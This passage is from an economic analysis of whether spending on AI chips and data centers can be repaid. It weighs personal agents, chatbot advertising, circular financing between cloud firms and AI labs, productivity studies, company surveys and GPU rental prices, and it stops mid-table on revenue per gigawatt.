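Drug development looks more promising because delays are expensive. The Information reported in March that Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, says AI agents are shortening its clinical trials. Those drugs have brought in nearly $100 billion. If a future drug would earn $12 billion a year, selling it a month earlier would add about $1 billion in sales, so a company would pay a great deal for software that could reliably do that. But this is Novo's own account, and it doesn't show how much the company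 pays for the agents.

Models can already generate hypotheses and search data, but they can't yet predict a molecule's effects in people well enough for regulators to waive clinical trials. Better laboratory robots would help with the testing backlog, but it still takes months to see whether a drug works in patients. A chip bought in 2026 that lasts five years will be out of use before most drugs it helps discover go on sale, so any revenue that pays for it has to come from research budgets.

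### Personal agents

A personal agent does errands for one person, such as booking travel, answering email or buying groceries. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its version, Dots, in September for its more expensive plans and on December 2 opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request each time.

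Meta's rival agent, Muse, reached more people sooner. Mark Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). The sign-ups show that people are curious, but they don't measure how many still use Muse or what they would pay. Even if all 10 million paid $20 a month, that would be $2.4 billion a year.

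Charging separately for personal agents is hard. A ChatGPT subscriber who starts using Dots still pays $20 a month but costs OpenAI more, since agents use several times as much computing as chat. OpenAI earns more only if free users subscribe, or subscribers move to a more expensive plan, because of Dots. Matching the $34 billion coding market at $20 a month would take about 142 million subscribers, nearly three times as many as ChatGPT had in early 2026.

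Agents could also earn a commission. If an agent bought $2,000 worth of goods a year for each user and its owner kept 3%, the owner would earn $60 per user and need about 570 million users to match coding revenue. Stores would have to agree to pay, and those that already pay Google or Meta to find customers might take the commission out of their ad budgets.

Agents are not yet reliable enough to work where nobody checks them. A programmer can reject a coding agent's change before it does any harm, but an agent that buys the wrong flight has already spent the money. Agents also read email and web pages written by strangers, some of whom will try to trick them into sending money or private information. An agent that got 99% of its errands right would still make a mistake every few weeks for someone who gave it five a day. Banks, shops and airlines also have to decide whether to let agents in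 and who pays for their mistakes, and LinkedIn's resistance shows that some large websites would rather keep them out.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising is the only candidate that doesn't need better models. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and many ask for advice on what to buy. OpenAI has begun testing ads in ChatGPT's free version and its cheap Go plan. The early trial brought in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year, or about 9 cents for each non-paying user. To match coding's $34 billion, OpenAI would need to earn about $30 from each of them, roughly 340 times as much.

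That is less far-fetched than it sounds, because OpenAI had barely started when it reached the $100 million pace, and advertising businesses can be enormous. Meta's advertising brings in $63 billion a quarter, more than seven times the size of the coding market. Google became very rich by showing people advertisements while they were looking for something. A chatbot can do the same, and it may know more about what the person wants.

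People trust a chatbot partly because they think it isn't selling them anything. If users suspect that a hotel paid to be recommended, the product gets worse. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay free of advertising, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, confirms that the company's prospectus includes no advertising business. Anthropic can afford to forgo advertising revenue because its customers are mostly businesses.

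Advertising revenue is limited mainly by the size of advertisers' budgets. As with Meta's gains, money that advertisers move from Google to ChatGPT doesn't help the industry as a whole. The industry gains only from extra advertising, for example by small businesses that couldn't afford to make an advertisement without AI.

### AI research

AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones. PitchBook reports that Anthropic uses Claude to write more than 80% of its production code, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", or building AI that improves itself.

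Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published unusually detailed evidence on its use of AI for coding. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing and investment in how it organized the work.

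Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing progress since the October report, which would be a very fast change. But the two accounts can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab needs ever more research effort to keep its index rising at the same rate, and AI could be supplying most of the extra effort without making the index rise faster.

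Anthropic's account is closer to Kavukcuoglu's. Rijo found a new warning in its amended filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This is a forecast, and Anthropic has mixed motives for making it, because the company is about to sell shares and the forecast excites some investors and frightens others.

The missing capability is choosing what to try next without a person's help, which still seems some way off, given the 88% figure. Computing is the bottleneck outside the model, because often the only way to know whether a new training method works is to train a model with it. Most of Anthropic's computing budget already goes to research and other uses besides serving customers, and researchers with more ideas will want more chips to test them.

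When AI is used for AI research, the labs are mostly their own customers. The extra research keeps chips busy, but the money for it has to come from investors or from customers in other markets, so it shouldn't be counted as a new market like coding. It matters because it could open other markets sooner. If it doubled the pace of progress, an agent that would have been ready for remote work in 2030 might be ready in 2028, in time to help pay for chips bought this year.

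### How many markets like coding it would take

The table divides what customers would have to pay, as set out earlier (rows), by the low and high estimates of what businesses spend on coding (columns).

| What customers would have to pay | Number of coding-sized markets, at $34 billion | At $75 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, if chips last five years: $402 billion | 12 | 5 |
| 2028, if chips last five years: $788 billion | 23 | 11 |
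| 2028, if chips last three years: $1,070 billion | 31 | 14 |

These counts include coding and everything else that AI companies already sell. Anthropic's revenue is running at $81 billion a year, and The Information put OpenAI's at $25 billion a year in February, for a total of $106 billion. Subtracting that from $788 billion leaves $682 billion, or about 20 more markets of $34 billion each. Meta accounts for about a sixth of the hyperscalers' spending and could repay its part from its own advertising revenue, which would lower the 23 in the table to about 19.

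Coding will probably keep growing, which would make these numbers too high. Anthropic added $72 billion to its annualized revenue in the first ten months of 2026, about twice the low estimate of the coding market. If Anthropic and OpenAI both added revenue at that pace for another two years, the total would rise by about $350 billion. That would be extraordinary growth, but the 2028 total would still be more than $300 billion short of what customers would have to pay.

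If remote work, science, personal agents and advertising each only matched coding's $34 billion, they would bring in $136 billion. Coding would raise the total to $170 billion, less than half the revenue needed in 2027. So at least one of them has to be many times larger than coding is today, and only remote work involves wages on that scale.

If the other three reach $34 billion each and coding stays where it is, remote work would have to bring in about $650 billion in 2028. That would take more than 700 million people at the current $75 a month for an office user of Claude, or about 270 million at $200 a month, the price of Anthropic's most expensive individual plan. The $650 billion is only 6.5% of the roughly $10 trillion a year that the world pays for tasks AI could affect, but it is slightly more than the $620 billion that AI would save on those tasks under Acemoglu's original percentages.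 Agents would therefore have to be much more useful than the tools he had in mind, and employers would have to pay a large part of the savings to the companies that sell the agents.

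## Where the money comes from, and whether customers earn a return

Employers will keep paying for agents only if the agents save them money. Today's AI revenue is good evidence of such savings when it comes from buyers who gain from the purchase. It is weaker evidence when it comes from investors, through companies that sell at a loss, or from buyers whose tools have not yet helped them.

### How much of the demand is investors' money

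The journalist Ed Zitron, one of the AI industry's harshest critics, argues in *The AI Demand Bubble* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic supply the vast majority of AI revenue and of recent cloud growth at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He says the two labs can pay only because investors keep giving them tens of billions of dollars a year. The cloud companies are among those investors. In the first seven months of 2026, Google put $10 billion into Anthropic and promised up to $30 billion more, and Amazon's investment in OpenAI reached $50 billion.

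Microsoft's accounts best fit the argument in Zitron's *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft's AI revenue was about $34 billion in the year to June 2026 and that $24.1 billion (71%) came from OpenAI. In the next quarter Microsoft took in about $10 billion from OpenAI, a pace of $40 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year in February. It has probably grown a lot since, but OpenAI also rents computing from several other companies. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Investors are almost certainly still paying for a large part of that, as they did in 2025.

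Anthropic's accounts used to fit the argument too, but they have changed. The figures below are Sacra's, drawn from Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026.

| Anthropic, first nine months of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.5 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $4.4 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Cash from operations | –$2.0 billion | +$6.6 billion |

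In 2025 Anthropic spent $1.72 on computing for every dollar that customers paid, so investors had to cover the rest. By the third quarter of 2026, customers paid $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing. The cash figure makes the company look slightly better off than it is, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Still, its customers now cover its cloud bills, which removes about half of Zitron's case. His argument about the future is stronger. He cites a report in The Information that the two labs account for more than $1 trillion of the sales that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have under contract but haven't yet delivered. Neither lab can pay its share of that at today's revenue.

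In *Follow the Money* (2026), the investor Tyler Newton estimates how much money reaches the AI industry from outside. He counts only what consumers and businesses pay for AI products, and subtracts about $25 billion that makers of AI applications pass on to the labs, to avoid counting it twice. He gets $116 billion to $140 billion a year as of mid-2026. The labs spend about 60% of their revenue on computing, which gives data center owners roughly $55 billion a year on $2.1 trillion of investment since 2024, a yield of 2.6%. Replacing his $47 billion figure for Anthropic's annual revenue with its October pace of about $80 billion raises the yield to about 3.6%.

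Equipment that lasts seven to ten years has to earn 10% to 14% of its cost each year just to cover depreciation, so both yields are far too low. But some of the equipment hadn't been switched on yet, and Newton counts all of Meta's and Google's capital spending without counting any of the advertising revenue their chips help bring in.

### A circular deal, step by step

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI is a clear case. Microsoft put roughly $13 billion into OpenAI, and Newton notes that part of it was credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, instead of cash. For each $1 billion of credits, the deal works like this:

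1. Microsoft gives OpenAI the credits and receives a claim on OpenAI's future profits.
2. OpenAI uses the credits to train and run models on Azure.
3. Microsoft records cloud revenue as OpenAI uses them up.

At this point Microsoft has up to $1 billion of extra revenue, and nobody outside the two companies has paid anything. If the computing cost Microsoft, say, $600 million to provide, it has in effect spent $600 million on a stake in OpenAI. That can be a good investment. If ChatGPT's subscribers later pay OpenAI enough for it to keep renting Azure, the credits will have worked like a shop's loan to a new customer. Otherwise, the revenue stops when the investment runs out. Newton considers such deals neither fraudulent nor unusual, so long as nobody presents the revenue as proof of demand to raise more money.

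Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is also too small to explain most of its sales to OpenAI. The $13 billion, spread over several years, is little more than half of what Microsoft took in from OpenAI in the last financial year alone. OpenAI has raised about $180 billion since 2024, mostly from other investors, so those sales depend more on other investors' money than on Microsoft's. Google's deal with Anthropic is larger in proportion, since the full $40 billion would cover a third of the $121.3 billion that Anthropic owes Google for computing.

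Stakes in the labs also raise the suppliers' reported profits. Rijo found that in one quarter of early 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than it earned from advertising. Most such gains come from investors valuing Anthropic more highly, and they would reverse if the valuation fell. Amazon's profits are a better guide to whether its data centers are paying off once these gains are subtracted.

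### Who Anthropic's customers are

A lab that depends on a few buyers could lose much of its revenue in a month. In 2025 two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which cites an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer supplied more than 10%. By Sacra's figures, customers outside the five largest paid about $13.4 billion in the third quarter, more than Anthropic's total revenue in the second. According to Rijo, more than 1,900 customers spend over $1 million a year, and about 250 of them spend over $10 million.

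Anthropic has also come to depend more on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which handled 47% of its sales in 2025, up from 11% in 2023. They act mostly as resellers. A company that already uses Amazon's cloud can buy Claude there and pay for it on the same bill, and Amazon or Google keeps about 16 cents of each dollar. These sales aren't circular, because the buyer is still an outside company. But Amazon and Google collect the money, can see Anthropic's prices and sell competing models, which gives them a strong position when they negotiate with Anthropic over computing.

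This arrangement also makes Anthropic's revenue look larger than it would under another accounting method. If a customer pays $100 through Amazon, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $16 selling cost, rather than $84 of revenue. OpenAI reportedly told investors that this inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The difference was only $351 million in 2025. If the same proportions held, it would be about $2.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or 7.5% of revenue, which is roughly in line with OpenAI's claim. Anthropic says accounting rules require it to record the full amount because it sets the price and delivers the service.

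It is harder to tell how many of the labs' customers also depend on investors' money. Newton estimates that companies building applications on top of the models have raised $100 billion to $150 billion since 2024 and pay the labs $25 billion in fees, more than a quarter of the labs' revenue. Their own customers pay them $50 billion to $70 billion a year, so as a group they aren't just passing venture capital on to the labs. Some of them probably are, and a lab would lose those customers if they could no longer raise money.

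### Who uses the chips

The best-known AI labs use less than half of all AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips running at the end of 2025 had as much computing power as about 16 million H100 chips, which Nvidia released in 2022. It calls its figures for individual labs tentative.

| User | H100 equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | about 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
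| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | about 4% |
| The AI labs inside Google and Meta | about 2.4 million | about 15% |
| Everyone else, and Google's and Meta's other uses | the rest | more than half |

Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting that computing would add at most another 5%. The rest includes smaller labs, companies that run open-weight models, and systems that choose videos and advertisements.

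Zitron's figures and Epoch AI's differ because they measure different things. Zitron counts the computing that cloud companies sell, most of which seems to go to the two labs. Epoch AI also counts chips that companies use for their own products, and those chips produce no cloud revenue. The data center owners are therefore less exposed to the labs than Microsoft's AI revenue suggests.

That protection is shrinking. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, though part of the increase reflects the high price of short-term capacity. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. By the time chips bought in 2026 wear out, their owners may depend on the two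 labs nearly as much as Zitron says they do now.

### What AI earns inside search and advertising

Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. The rest goes to its AI lab and to products such as search and YouTube. By outside estimates, Meta split its chips about evenly in mid-2025 between advanced AI research and recommender systems, which decide what people see on Instagram and Facebook. The recommender systems now use large transformers, the same design that language models use, so they can run on the same expensive chips.

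Meta told investors in July 2025 that a new AI model for choosing ads had raised conversions, meaning purchases or sign-ups that follow an ad, by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. If advertisers paid in proportion, a 4% gain on Meta's current advertising revenue of about $252 billion a year would be worth about $10 billion a year. Meta needs $28 billion to $30 billion a year to cover its 2026 capital spending, so three improvements of that size would pay for it. Meta can measure such gains well by letting the old model choose ads for a random group of users and comparing the results. But it chooses which results to announce, and is unlikely to announce disappointing ones.

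In October 2025 Meta said that advertisers were spending at a rate of $60 billion a year through tools in which AI runs the whole campaign. Most of those advertisers were already buying ads from Meta, and the gain from AI is only the part of the $60 billion they wouldn't have spent otherwise.

### Trials with individual workers

A well-known trial of AI at work found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards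 they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The tools have changed so much since early 2025 that the slowdown in the METR trial matters less today than the gap between how fast participants believed they worked and how fast they were measured to work. Many figures for AI's benefits come from asking people, including the nearly seven hours a week that scientists told Codreanu and colleagues they save. The trial gives a reason to distrust such answers, even when people have just finished the work.

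METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and described the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten programmers from the original trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thought both estimates were probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. They turned down paid work for this reason, which suggests that they valued AI highly, though the first trial showed that programmers can misjudge how much it helps them.

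Larger trials inside companies have found clearer gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen programmers access to GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced programmers gained most, which may explain part of the difference from METR's results with veteran programmers.

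Office work has shown smaller effects. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 office workers at 66 companies for six months after half of them got Microsoft's Copilot. Those with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, on average, but their time in meetings didn't change. At an illustrative $60 an hour, that time saved is worth about $340 a month, roughly eleven times the $30 a month Copilot cost at the time.

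But an employer earns that $340 only if the worker does something useful with the time saved. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 2023 and 2024 and matched the answers to official pay records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Two years after ChatGPT came out, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect of more than 1% on pay or hours worked.

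None of these trials covers the agents that businesses began buying in large numbers in 2026, which do whole jobs instead of suggesting lines of code or drafting emails. The nearest evidence is Sarkar's *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), which found that companies using the code editor Cursor completed 39% more code changes after its agent became the default. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the study didn't assign companies at random, and more code changes don't always mean more useful software, but it covers the product that companies now spend the most on.

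### What companies report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the best survey of companies, covers almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives who used AI themselves used it for only about an hour and a half a week.

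The executives expected more from the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% through 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer staff. Across the whole American economy, the extra output would be worth about $260 billion a year and the saved wages about $130 billion. The total of $390 billion is about half of the $788 billion that customers worldwide would have to pay in 2028 if chips last five years. If every company in the world did equally well, the total would be about $1.3 trillion, and AI sellers would have to collect 60% of it. These totals are generous, since extra output also needs extra materials. Even if the executives are right about their own companies, the gains they expect are barely large enough to pay for the buildout. They answered before most of them could have seen what the agents of 2026 can do, and may expect more now.

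Official surveys find fewer users, mostly because they count small businesses. The US Census Bureau's survey put AI use at about 18% of American firms in the winter of 2025–26, after it began asking about use in any business function, not only in producing goods and services. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, and that 55% of large ones did. Each firm counts equally in these figures, whatever its size, so they understate how much of the workforce has access to AI. Many businesses still don't use it, which leaves room for growth but also suggests that many owners don't yet see a reason to.

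The most quoted figure on returns is also one of the weakest. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from a project at MIT called NANDA, claimed that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, despite $30 billion to $40 billion of spending. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 answers from managers at four conferences and read about 300 public AI projects. The 95% comes from how far companies got with each kind of tool:

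| Share of organizations that | General chatbots | Tools built for a particular business task |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into it | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put it into use successfully | 40% | 5% |

Only 20% of organizations had piloted a custom tool, so the 5% that succeeded were about one in four of those that tried, not one in twenty. For general chatbots, four in five pilots succeeded. The researchers also looked for a measurable effect on profit within about six months, so a company that hadn't measured anything counted the same as one that had lost money. And NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had an interest in finding that existing tools fall short. The report does fit the other surveys in that over 90% of the companies had employees who used their own chatbots for work, while only 40% had bought an official subscription. If those employees use the time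 they save to finish early, the gain won't appear in the employer's accounts.

In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported cost savings below 10%. Bain concluded from this that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios. But many of the other companies may have saved more than 10%, which would be a large gain for a new tool. Costs are also part of the problem, and they can rise without any extra work getting done. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so a customer paying by the token pays more unless the price per token falls.

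### AI in the national accounts

If AI makes companies more productive, output per hour should eventually rise across the economy. So far, AI shows up in the economic data mainly as investment. Three Bank of Italy economists, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), find in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that American purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Information technology accounted for more than all of the growth in private fixed investment, because spending on housing and other buildings fell.

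Data center investment adds less to American GDP than its size suggests, because GDP counts only what a country produces. Suppose an American company buys a $100,000 server assembled in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100,000, imports rise by the same amount, and American GDP doesn't change. Only work done in the United States counts, such as chip design and construction. Much of the boom in American investment figures is therefore production in Asia.

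Data centers add to GDP when they are built and again when they sell their services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that, at current prices and rates of use, new AI data centers could soon add about as much through sales as they did through construction. This forecast is based on capacity and holds only if customers keep buying at those prices, and the debate over the buildout is about whether they will. The researchers leave out effects on productivity because these are too new to measure reliably.

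The accounts also treat business customers differently from consumers. A $20 ChatGPT subscription bought at home counts as consumption and adds directly to GDP. If a law firm buys $10,000 of tokens, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $10,000 and the law firm's falls by the same amount, because the tokens are one of its costs. GDP rises only if the firm does more work for its clients. If it does the same work in fewer hours, GDP stays the same but output per hour rises. Since businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, the company's large growth could barely show up in the national accounts until its customers produce more or work fewer hours.

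### The lag argument

Economists who expect large productivity gains from AI have a good explanation for why they haven't appeared, which is that earlier technologies also took years to produce them. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." About eight years later American productivity growth roughly doubled and stayed high for almost a decade. Electricity took longer. David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how factories first swapped one big steam engine for one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

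*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how adopting a new technology affects a company's measured productivity. The company spends money on retraining staff and redesigning jobs, which accountants record as a cost although it works more like an investment. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises afterward. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) found this initial fall among American manufacturers between 2017 and 2021, when adopting AI lowered productivity by about 1.3 percentage points in the short run. Older companies did worst. Adopters that survived the adjustment tended to grow faster later.

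The email trial fits this explanation too. Workers could change how they handled their own inbox as soon as they got Copilot, but they couldn't shorten meetings on their own. Programmers had less to reorganize, and the gains and revenue came first in coding.

But a technology with no large benefits would produce the same flat statistics. If the benefits are only delayed, companies that have reorganized should be pulling ahead. For example, an insurer that rebuilt its claims department around agents in 2026 should be handling more claims per employee by 2027 than a similar insurer that only bought subscriptions. Executives' reports of past gains should also begin to catch up with their forecasts. The forecast gain of 1.4% over three years is nearly half a percent a year, so if Yotzov and colleagues ask again in 2027 and more than 80% still report no effect, the executives will have been too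 optimistic. Later, output per hour should rise faster in industries that use AI heavily than in those that don't, though ordinary fluctuations could hide a difference of half a percent for several years.

Customers' spending is an earlier hint of whether they earn a return. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year, and companies rarely do that for a tool their managers think is useless. But managers can misjudge a tool's value, as METR's programmers did, and some of the extra use was wasteful.

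The lag is also a bigger problem for AI than it was for electricity. Factory owners could wait decades for electricity to pay off because a power station lasted for decades, but a chip bought in 2026 may earn good money for only three to five years. If companies need ten years to reorganize around AI, the people who paid for today's chips won't get their money back, even though the economists will have been right about AI's usefulness.

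## Which measurements would separate the positions

Chips bought in 2026 will earn most of their money by about 2030, so the useful evidence is whatever can tell the three positions apart before then. Several of the most quoted figures about AI can't, because they could keep rising for another year or two whichever position is right:

- Capex rises when companies are afraid of falling behind, and Lee and Greenbaum forecast it without trying to predict demand.
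- Token counts rise when agents reread their own work, or when sellers nearly give tokens away. In 2025, Burch writes, some subscribers paying $200 a month used up to $35,000 worth of tokens.
- Benchmark scores can keep improving after customers have stopped paying for the improvement.
- Share prices show what investors expect, and investors expected a lot from railways in 1845.
- Total users can double while revenue hardly moves, since most chatbot users pay nothing.

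The positions do disagree about the measurements below. "Competition" stands for the view that AI stays useful while its builders lose money.

| Measurement | Saturation predicts | New markets predict | Competition predicts | Latest reading | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from uses less than two years old | Falls toward zero | Stays high | Stays high, at thin margins | Claude Code: about 18% of Anthropic's revenue (February 2026) | Sellers decide what counts as new |
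| Spending by the same customers over time | Levels off | Grows for years | Levels off while their use grows | About nine times the year before, at Anthropic | They started small, and some prices rose |
| Price premium of the newest model over last year's | Shrinks | Lasts | Large at release, gone within months | Indirect: models under six months old supplied over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | Shows a preference for new models, but not its price |
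| Rents for older chips | Fall, and chips sit idle | Hold up | Fall, but chips stay busy | H100: $2.74 an hour (October 2026) | Indexes disagree widely |
| Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Falls as capacity grows | Holds up as capacity grows | Falls toward cost | $9.7 billion to $18.7 billion on five-year contracts | Short contracts pay far more |
| Share of computing sold to buyers outside the AI industry | Stays small | Rises | Rises, often through open models | At most 29% of Microsoft's AI revenue (year to June 2026) | A bank that buys Claude counts as a lab's demand |
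| Customers' measured output | Barely rises | Rises where companies reorganize | Rises in the same way | Over 80% of surveyed companies saw no productivity effect | Most answered before the agents of 2026 |

No single measurement is enough. If customers produced much more, that would be evidence against saturation, but the gain could go to them rather than to the AI sellers. An analyst would also need the sellers' profits to choose between new markets and competition. If customers' output rose while Anthropic's margin after all computing costs fell from 45% to 10%, competition would be the better explanation.

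The premium for the newest model is especially hard to measure. Claude 4 Sonnet's list price was no higher than its predecessor's, although customers plainly preferred it. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* gives a daily price per million tokens across frontier and open-weight models, but this blended price can't show the gap between any two of them. A better measure would be what customers pay per finished job on the newest model and on its predecessor while both are on sale.

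### What older chips rent for

Rents for AI chips rose for most of the past year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which surveys neoclouds and their customers, put a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, an H100 rented around the clock brings in about $24,000 a year, four years after its release. That is well above the $13,200 a year needed to pay off a $50,000 chip in five years.

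That favors a long useful life. In May 2026 Lee and Greenbaum thought rents for the H100 and the older A100 were high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. But they said the rents might only reflect an extreme shortage of capacity, which would end when enough new chips arrived.

The indexes also measure different things. In the same October week, the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53, 29% above the transaction index, from only 36 listings. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks advertised prices by the age of the chip:

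| Chips released | Median hourly price, October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Earlier | $1.77 | $1.06 |

Most of the chips in the newest group weren't widely available in October 2024, so some of that increase comes from better chips joining the group. The chips in the middle row, which are three to six years old, are a more useful comparison. They rent for slightly more than chips of that age did two years ago, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI chips are worthless after three years.

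The rental market for Nvidia chips turned down in late November. SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, Parekh reports. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. An index of actual deals from the company Ornn had fallen 16% from its recent peak for the H200 and 24% for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) traces the SpaceX and Anthropic reports to a SemiAnalysis note to institutional clients. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that some sellers have servers they can't sell.

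Elon Musk replied that SpaceX's average rent was rising. He said deployments of up to about 5,000 chips are getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters cost more, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but other data also look mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B300's implied rental price fell 5.7% in the week to November 28, while prices for the B200, H100 and H200 rose.

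Even the B300's lower price of $10.85 an hour is far above what a data center needs to charge. Under Lee and Greenbaum's cost assumptions, renting out a newer Rubin processor for about $3.13 an hour, plus 24 cents for electricity, would return 10% on the chip and its share of the building if the chip is busy for five years. Rents could fall by two thirds and still cover that. So the November cuts show a shortage easing, and aren't yet evidence that the buildout will lose money.

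They also don't show that demand has stopped growing. JPMorgan expected shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, a 43% increase. New American rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which will probably free up more capacity for American customers. If supply grows by 43% and demand by 30%, rents fall even though demand is growing quickly. And 50,000 H200s are a small part of Anthropic's computing capacity, which it is expanding quickly.

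The share of chips in use would help to explain a longer fall in rents. If the chips stayed busy, customers would be getting more work for their money, as the competition view predicts. If the chips sat idle even at low rents, saturation would be more likely. Rents are public, but owners rarely publish how busy their chips are.

Public data on chip rental prices are improving. In July, SemiAnalysis complained that there were very few well-built rent indexes apart from its own, which it has a commercial reason to promote. On December 1, S&P Global introduced 16 daily prices for four Nvidia chips, the H100, H200, B200 and B300. They cover ordinary rentals and cheaper ones that the owner can interrupt, and S&P states them per hour and per million output tokens (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Traders and cloud companies still have to adopt them.

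### Revenue per gigawatt

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $50 billion to build, and he put its revenue at $40 billion a year. At that rate a data center would repay its construction cost in about 15 months, not counting running costs. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared his revenue figure with contracts and found that it matches only the shortest contracts.

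| How long the buyer is committed | Contract | Millions of dollars per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about 40 |
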